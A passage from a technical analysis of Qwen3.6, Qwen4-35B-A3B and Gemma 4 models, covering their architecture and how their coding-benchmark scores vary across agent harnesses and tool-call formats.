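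One possible explanation is that the older model often failed to write tool calls in the format OpenCode expects. To run a command, a model has to write the tool's name and inputs in an exact format. If it gets the format wrong, or describes the command instead of calling the tool, the command doesn't run.

Even a low error rate could produce such a score. Suppose the older model was as skilled as Qwen3.5-27B, each attempt took 50 tool calls, and one faulty call ruined the attempt. An error rate of 3.6% per call would then lower the score from 27.2 to 4.4. In practice, a harness usually reports the error and the model can try again, so the real rate would have to be higher.

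The older model may instead have ignored the written guides or stopped working too early. Records of the failed attempts would show which explanation is right, but Alibaba's post doesn't include any. More reliable tool calls would help people who use OpenCode, but they would help less in a harness the older model already handled well.

The model improved on LiveCodeBench, which mainly requires writing a correct program, and on HMMT February 2026, a mathematics competition, where its score rose from 78.7 to 83.6. Tool format is less likely to explain these gains, so some of the improvement seems to be in problem-solving.

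### A retrained version

Because the weights are open, other developers can train the model further. Phai-A1-35B-1M, a retrained version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 418 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (83.6%), according to its developers. That is 51 more tasks than Alibaba reported for the original model.

Phai-A1's makers haven't published their harness, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the retraining. Running the original model in the same harness would be the most useful comparison. The score should also be checked for memorised answers. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the benchmark's tasks, which leaves 418, the same number that Phai-A1 solved. Unless it solved every one of those 418, it also passed some of the faulty tests, which often reject correct solutions.

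### What Qwen4-35B-A3B keeps and adds

Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on December 4, 2026, has the same expert layout as the two older models. Each layer has 256 experts and uses eight routed experts and one shared expert per token, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report. The language model has 35 billion parameters. The total on Hugging Face is 57 billion because it includes 20 billion for a lookup table for short sequences of tokens and 2 billion for the multi-token prediction module.

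Alibaba had tried out the new architecture in August in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) described the model as an early look at Qwen4. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes changes to the attention layers, the embeddings and the residual connections, which carry each token's vector from layer to layer. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (PyTorchKR, 2026) lists the same three changes for the flagship Qwen4-Max. Qwen4-35B-A3B probably shares the design, though its exact settings may differ.

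The Qwen team tested each part by training or running models with and without it. The scores in the table are averages over eight tests for sparse attention and nine for the others. Because the models and training data varied from row to row, scores can be compared only within a row.

| Part of the design | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, instead of full attention throughout | 49.9 | 53.8 |
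| Sparse attention in place of the remaining full attention | 75.9 | 76.8 |
| Lookup table for short token sequences | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| Gated residual | 50.9 | 54.7 |

The first row concerns a feature that Qwen3.6 already has. Its figures, which the Qwen3-Next announcement did not include, come from models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. A third version, which used sliding-window attention instead of Gated DeltaNet, averaged 51.2.

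### Sparse attention and the million-token context

In Qwen3.6, every fourth layer compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next replaces this with a search followed by attention to a small selection:

1. A small component called an indexer groups the earlier tokens into blocks of four and computes one averaged key for each block.
2. It compares the current token with these keys and gives every block a score.
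3. It selects the 512 highest-scoring blocks, or 2,048 tokens, and adds any tokens at the end that don't yet fill a block.
4. The layer applies ordinary softmax attention to the selected tokens only.

With a million earlier tokens, the indexer scores 250,000 blocks and the attention step uses about 0.2% of the text. In the Qwen team's measurements, the attention calculation at that length was 7.6 times as fast when reading a prompt and 4.9 times as fast when writing.

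The keys and values of all earlier tokens still have to stay in memory, because the next token may need different blocks. TechNode reports that Qwen4's combination of linear and sparse attention reduces memory requirements. The reduction probably comes mainly from the linear layers, which Qwen3.6 also has.

The team first trained only the indexer, on about 2 billion tokens, to imitate the choices of full attention. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention on about 200 billion more tokens. In the team's experiments with models of the 35B-A3B size, sparse attention matched full attention on the retrieval test RULER while cutting the indexer's running time by three quarters.

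Flash-Next's results at greater lengths are mixed. In the version of MRCR used here, the model has to retrieve the right one of eight similar items in a text.

| Test | Context length | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | up to 128K | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| RULER | 512K to 1M | 90.1 | 93.0 |
| MRCR | 256K | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| MRCR | 512K | 30.7 | 40.5 |
| MRCR | 1M | 20.7 | 26.4 |

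MRCR scores collapse beyond 256K tokens, the length of the texts used in the sparse-attention training. This is a reason to test how well Qwen4-35B-A3B uses its native million-token context before relying on it.

### A lookup table outside the graphics card

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. Flash-Next uses the short n-grams that end at each token to look up learned vectors in a large table. For "City" in "New York City", for example, it might look up "York City" and "New York City". The second layer then adds the retrieved vectors to the token's own vector, and a gate controls how much of them is added.

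The table can stay in ordinary memory because the addresses depend only on the text, so the software can fetch the entries while the graphics card computes the first layer. It can't reliably fetch experts in advance, because the router chooses them from vectors the model hasn't computed yet. 智东西 reports that Unsloth's 3-bit version of Qwen4-35B-A3B needs 18 GB of memory and 20 GB of space on a solid-state drive.

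In the Qwen team's experiments, a table with 50 times as many entries as the ordinary vocabulary raised scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 32.5 to 37.3. Enlarging the table to 200 times the vocabulary lowered the training loss further, and scores on Chinese knowledge tests kept rising, but the MATH score fell to 35.3.

The table was useful only when it was added without removing experts. When the team removed experts to keep total parameters the same, average loss improved slightly at the best setting, but benchmark results showed no clear gain. This supports keeping all 256 experts in Qwen4.

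### Four paths between layers

In Qwen3.6, each layer adds its result to a single vector per token, so information from early layers mixes with everything later layers add. The gated residual keeps four vectors per token instead. Each attention or expert block reads a mixture of the four, with a separate gate for every number, and adds its result to all of them at different strengths.

The Qwen team found that in trained models, one of the four paths carried information from the first layer deep into the network, while the other three mostly connected nearby layers. In one comparison, the first layer's Gated DeltaNet output made up 13.8% of the input to the attention step at layer 15, compared with 2.0% without the gated residual.

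This change also adds active parameters. oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a Japanese news report on Hugging Face's post about the model, gives an active count of about 3.8 billion, while Qwen's model card gives approximately 3 billion, according to TechNode. The count calculated earlier for Qwen3.6 was 2.95 billion. If Qwen4 has the same number of layers and vector width, the gated residual adds about 0.34 billion. Counting the input vocabulary table would add another 0.51 billion, bringing the total to about 3.8 billion.

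Most of these experiments measured models before post-training, which can change the result. The team also tried letting each block read only two of the four paths, which looked almost harmless in pre-training. They dropped the change because it clearly reduced quality after post-training.

### Comparing Qwen3.6 with Qwen4

Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 51.7 on NL2Repo, compared with 29.4 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 20.5 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In April, Alibaba ran at least some of the models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, with up to 900 turns. 智东西 doesn't give the settings for Qwen4. Qwen4's 22-point gain over Qwen3.6 is larger than the 16-point range in GPT-5's Terminal-Bench scores across harnesses, so a change of settings probably doesn't account for all of it.

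Alibaba changed the training as well as the architecture, so the comparison can't show how much the new architecture contributed. According to 智东西, the company trained Qwen4 on realistic office work and long tasks, and taught it to finish in fewer turns with shorter reasoning.

A version 4 score for Qwen3.6 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, cannot be compared with Qwen4-35B-A3B's score of 25 on version 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 in October, adding two tests, revising three and removing three others. The dense Qwen3.8-27B scores 52 on version 4.1.1 in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, but only 20 on version 5 in Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis has also started a separate Progress Index to track models on one continuous scale.

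On version 5, Qwen4-35B-A3B is 5 points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B and costs $0.55 per task, about a sixth as much as that model. It also beat Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on 6 of the 12 tests that Alibaba published, including DeepSWE, a software engineering test (61.8 to 58.7). Flash-Next has the same kind of architecture and more than three times as many parameters, so Qwen4's lead on those tests probably comes from better training. Flash-Next was well ahead on FrontierCode, another coding test (27.1 to 16.1).

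## Comparison with Gemma 4-31B and other dense models

Google released Gemma 4-31B in April 2026, also under the Apache 2.0 licence. It has 30.7 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, about ten times as many as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses.

Like the Qwen model, Gemma combines full attention with a kind of attention that needs less computation. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists 60 layers and a context length of 256K tokens. Most layers use sliding-window attention over the latest 1,024 tokens. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a ratio of five such layers to one full-attention layer. Gemma therefore has ten full-attention layers, as many as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. These layers save memory by using the same vectors as both keys and values. Even so, Gemma's KV cache takes up 1.10 GB at 32K tokens with one byte per number, while Qwen's would take up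 about 0.34 GB.

### Alibaba's comparison

Alibaba Cloud published scores for both models in April. The table shows a selection.

| Test | Gemma 4-31B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.0 | 73.4 | +21.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 35.7 | 49.5 | +13.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 42.9 | 51.5 | +8.6 |
| NL2Repo | 15.5 | 29.4 | +13.9 |
| MCPMark | 18.1 | 37.0 | +18.9 |
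| TAU3-Bench | 67.5 | 67.2 | −0.3 |
| VITA-Bench | 43.0 | 35.6 | −7.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.0 | 80.4 | +0.4 |
| GPQA | 84.3 | 86.0 | +1.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.2 | 85.2 | 0.0 |

The two models are about equal at writing a single program (LiveCodeBench) and at answering knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro). Qwen's large leads are on tasks that involve working through a software project or operating other programs over many steps. If these scores are right, Gemma can program about as well but has had less training as a coding agent. Gemma matched Qwen on TAU3-Bench's customer-service tasks and beat it on VITA-Bench, which simulates services such as food delivery and travel booking, so it doesn't lack tool skills in general.

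Gemma's scores in the table probably come from two sources. Its MMLU-Pro, GPQA and LiveCodeBench scores are identical to the ones Google published, so Alibaba seems to have copied them. Google's report and model card give no SWE-bench Verified score. The 52.0 on that benchmark comes from Alibaba's internal harness, which Alibaba presumably developed with its own models.

### The low score of Gemma 4-26B-A4B

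Another result from the same harness gives more reason for doubt. Gemma 4-26B-A4B, Google's sparse model, has 25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active, and uses 8 of 128 experts plus a shared one in each layer. It scored 77.1 on LiveCodeBench, close to the dense Gemma 4-31B's 80.0, but only 17.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a third of the dense model's score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Alibaba ran in the public harness Terminus-2, it scored 34.2, four-fifths of the dense model's 42.9.

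Google's own tests show where the sparse model is weak. τ²-Bench measures tool use in customer service. Terminal Bench Hard tests command-line work, and its scores aren't comparable with those on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Test | Gemma 4-12B (dense) | Gemma 4-26B-A4B (sparse) | Gemma 4-31B (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 77.2 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| GPQA | 78.8 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 72.0 | 77.1 | 80.0 |
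| τ²-Bench, airline | 75.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 77.6 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 54.4 | 43.0 | 69.3 |
| Terminal Bench Hard | 18.0 | 14.0 | 36.0 |

The sparse model's low SWE-bench score probably reflects some real weakness, because the model also did badly at command-line work when Google tested it. But a mismatch with Alibaba's harness probably lowered the score too. The sparse model called tools as successfully as the 31B model in the airline and retail tasks, and a model that can do that and write good programs should fix more than 17% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified.

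The table also compares sparse and dense models within the Gemma family. By the geometric-mean rule, Gemma 4-26B-A4B should be about as capable as a dense model with 10 billion parameters. It clearly beat the dense 12B model on knowledge, science and programming questions, but fell behind it on the telecom and command-line tasks. The 12B model handles images differently and had its own training run, so sparsity may not be the only cause of these differences.

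### Both models in the same harnesses

Red Hat, a software company, tested Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses that neither Google nor Alibaba made. According to Red Hat's *Coding Agent Bench*, each score comes from one attempt at each of the 500 tasks. Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* lists these results:

| Harness | Gemma 4-31B (8-bit) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (4-bit) | Qwen3.6-27B (8-bit) |
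|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 61.2 | 63.2 | 69.4 |
| OpenCode | 60.6 | 54.8 | 64.2 |
| Pi | 57.4 | 65.0 | 69.4 |
| Average | 59.7 | 61.0 | 67.7 |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leads Gemma by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 21.4 in Alibaba's table. In OpenCode, Gemma is ahead. Gemma scored 5 to 9 points higher in these harnesses than in Alibaba's, and Qwen scored 8 to 19 points lower.

Gemma's results in Claude Code may be too low, because execution errors ended 7% of its runs there, compared with 0.2% of Qwen's. Red Hat doesn't explain the errors. Qwen's results may also be too low, because Red Hat ran it at lower precision than Gemma. Four-bit weights made little difference in the tests described earlier, but those tests didn't include SWE-bench.

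One leaderboard isn't enough to determine the size of the gap. The newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 94.0 in OpenCode and 63.2 in Pi, so some combinations of model and harness work very badly in Red Hat's setup. That 30.8-point spread is unusually wide. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) found that two other models' success rates each varied by no more than 8 points across three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks.

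Another independent test supports Alibaba's score for its own model. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a public harness built at Amazon and adjusted slightly for each family of models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 72.9 in this harness over five runs of SWE-bench Verified, close to Alibaba's 73.4. The model can therefore solve about 73% of the tasks with a well-matched harness. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of Gemma, so its best possible score is unknown. Qwen's real advantage over Gemma in software repair is probably well below 21 points, but it could be larger than Red Hat's average of 1.3.

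### Tool calls in the wrong format

Gemma 4 has its own format for tool calls, which may explain some of its low scores. Many models write a call's inputs in JSON, a standard format that puts text in quotation marks. Gemma instead marks the beginning and end of text with a special token, so software needs a separate parser, such as vLLM's *gemma4_tool_parser*, to read its calls.

This software had faults in the weeks before Alibaba published its results:

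- On April 6, Rih0z (2026) reported that one of vLLM's parsers cut off text at the first quotation mark inside it. If the model asked a tool to write `print("done")`, the tool would receive only `print(`. The fault affected a parser for offline use, so it wouldn't have mattered to a harness that used vLLM's server.
- Another change to vLLM, under review by April 5, repaired Gemma's tool calls and reasoning in conversations with several turns. The developer bbrowning (2026), in *[Tool] `adjust_request` to reasoning parser, and Gemma4 fixes*, also corrected the chat template, which turns a conversation into the text that the model reads.
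- Google's template needed repairs as well. The change that lucianommartins, in *fix*, proposed for a smaller Gemma 4 model makes the template reject badly formed inputs. It had previously turned them into faulty calls without any warning. The change also keeps the model's reasoning through a chain of tool calls.

According to Google's model card, Gemma's reasoning should stay in the prompt between tool calls. If a harness removes it, the model has to work out its plan again after every command.

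The forum thread *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request* also describes how a malformed call becomes part of the conversation and the model copies the error in later calls. On a 50-step task, an early error like this could use up the whole attempt.

Even correctly formatted tools can suit one model better than another. Gupta and colleagues found that Grok 4.20 did poorly with one tool for both viewing and editing files, but better when they split it into separate tools with the same functions. GPT models tended to make edits in a particular patch format. Alibaba may have trained Qwen's models with tools very similar to those in its own harness.

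Alibaba hasn't published records of Gemma's attempts or said which software it used to run the model. Format failures are therefore a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody can calculate how much. Counting the calls that the harness failed to parse would show how much they contributed.

### Alibaba's own dense models

Qwen3.6-27B allows a better comparison of sparse and dense designs. It came out six days after the sparse model and also has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer. According to a copy of Alibaba's model card uploaded by the Hugging Face user Terom, it has 64 layers, vectors of 5,120 numbers, and an ordinary feed-forward network in place of the experts. The card lists the same coding test settings as the sparse model's release post.

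Gupta and colleagues tested both models and the older dense Qwen3.5-27B, so Alibaba's results can be checked against those from a second harness. They ran Terminal-Bench without time or memory limits.

| Test | Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Alibaba's | 73.4 | 75.0 | 77.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gupta and colleagues' | 72.9 | 74.4 | 76.2 |
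| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus-2, run by Alibaba | 51.5 | 41.6 | 59.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gupta and colleagues' | 48.8 | 50.8 | 56.0 |

In both harnesses, Qwen3.6-27B leads the sparse model by 3 to 4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7 to 8 points on Terminal-Bench. In Red Hat's tests, its average lead on SWE-bench Verified was larger, at 6.7 points, but the sparse model had the disadvantage of lower precision.

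The comparison with Qwen3.5-27B depends much more on the harness. In Alibaba's table, the sparse model leads by 10 points on Terminal-Bench, which supports the company's claim that the new model outperforms an older dense one. In the second harness, it is 2 points behind. Alibaba's low score for Qwen3.5-27B doesn't seem to be a mistake, since *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a similar 40.1 ± 1.6. The older model is apparently better at command-line work than its scores in some harnesses suggest.

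This affects estimates of how much the Qwen3.6 series improved. The Terminal-Bench score rose by 17.7 points between the two dense models in Alibaba's tests, but by only 5.2 in those of Gupta and colleagues. Much of the larger gain may come from Qwen3.6 working better with Terminus-2. The same could be true of the 11-point gain between the two sparse models, which Gupta and colleagues' results don't cover.

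The dense model's lead over Qwen3.6-35B-A3B varies greatly between tests:

| Test | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B | Dense model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 85.2 | 86.2 | 1.0 |
| GPQA | 86.0 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.4 | 83.9 | 3.5 |
| Claw-Eval, average | 68.7 | 72.4 | 3.7 |
| NL2Repo | 29.4 | 36.2 | 6.8 |
| Claw-Eval, success in all three attempts | 50.0 | 60.6 | 10.6 |
| SkillsBench | 28.7 | 48.2 | 19.5 |

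The sparse model scores slightly below the dense model on knowledge questions and further below it on long tasks. It also seems less consistent, because the gap on Claw-Eval is much wider when a model has to succeed three times in a row. These results fit the earlier evidence that reasoning depends more on computation per token than factual recall does. But both models score so highly on MMLU-Pro that it can't show much difference between them. The SkillsBench gap could again come from the way each model works with OpenCode.

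The sparse model scored higher than Qwen3.6-27B on five image tests. Its largest lead, 58.9 to 56.1, was on SimpleVQA, a test of factual questions about images. The previous generation's sparse model also led on SimpleVQA, 58.3 to 56.0. The sparse models have about 8 billion more total parameters than the dense ones, so we would expect them to lead on factual questions if recall depends mainly on total size.

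### The computation saved

Qwen3.6-27B does about nine times as much arithmetic with its parameters per token as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B does. The difference per solved task is smaller because the sparse model uses more tokens and fails more often. Red Hat's SWE-bench Verified results allow a direct comparison, and the figures in the table include the arithmetic done in failed attempts.

| Harness | Tokens per solved task, 35B sparse | Tokens per solved task, 27B dense | Minutes per solved task, 35B sparse | Minutes per solved task, 27B dense |
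|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.5 million | 2.9 million | 9 | 20 |
| OpenCode | 1.7 million | 1.2 million | 11 | 19 |
| Pi | 2.5 million | 1.6 million | 11 | 20 |

The sparse model used 21–55% more tokens per solved task than the dense model. Since it does a ninth of the arithmetic per token, it would need only about a sixth as much arithmetic per solved task. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the reuse of cached prompts and the attention work that grows with the length of the text.

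In practice, the sparse model took about half as long per solved task. Running a project's tests takes the same time whichever model wrote the code, and the earlier measurements showed that sparse models use a smaller share of a graphics card's available speed. Gemma 4-31B was slower than both Qwen models in Claude Code and OpenCode. Across the three harnesses, it took 13 to 22 minutes per attempt, compared with 6 to 7 minutes for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

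At the compression used in the earlier RTX 3090 calculation, the sparse model needs less memory than the dense Qwen3.6-27B for a single conversation only beyond about 110,000 tokens. Its weights take up about 5 GB more, but the dense model's KV cache grows by 64 KiB per token, more than three times as fast as the sparse model's.

For someone with enough memory to run either model, the choice depends on how much trouble a failed attempt causes. If an automatic test can catch a bad repair, the sparse model can try again in the time the dense model would have needed for one attempt. If a person has to check every result, the dense model's higher success rate is probably worth the wait.

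Later training has mattered more than the choice between sparse and dense designs. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), where models have only a command line, the dense Qwen3.6-27B scored 70.0 and its successor Qwen3.8-27B scored 86.0. The sparse and dense Qwen3.6 models differ by only 3 to 7 points on the same benchmark. Some of the 16-point gain could come from memorised answers, given the contamination OpenAI found.

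### Images and video

Alibaba says that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B matches Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, on most image and video tests and beats it on some, but in Alibaba's table Qwen scored higher on all 17 tests with results for both models. It led by 1.3 points on SimpleVQA and by 13.8 on CC-OCR, which tests reading text in images. Qwen also beat Gemma 4-31B on 12 of 13 tests, losing by 76.9 to 75.3 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images. Gemma's score on that test matches the one Google reported. Low image resolution may have reduced Gemma's scores on other tests. Users can choose how many tokens Gemma uses for each image, and Google found that reducing the number from 1,120 to 280 lowered its score on InfographicVQA, a test of reading charts and posters, from 92.0 to 82.8. On OmniDocBench, a test of reading documents, Google's error rates would correspond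 to scores of about 87 with 1,120 tokens and 80 with 280. Alibaba lists 80.1 for Gemma and 89.9 for Qwen, so it may have used the lower setting, although the two companies may calculate the score differently.
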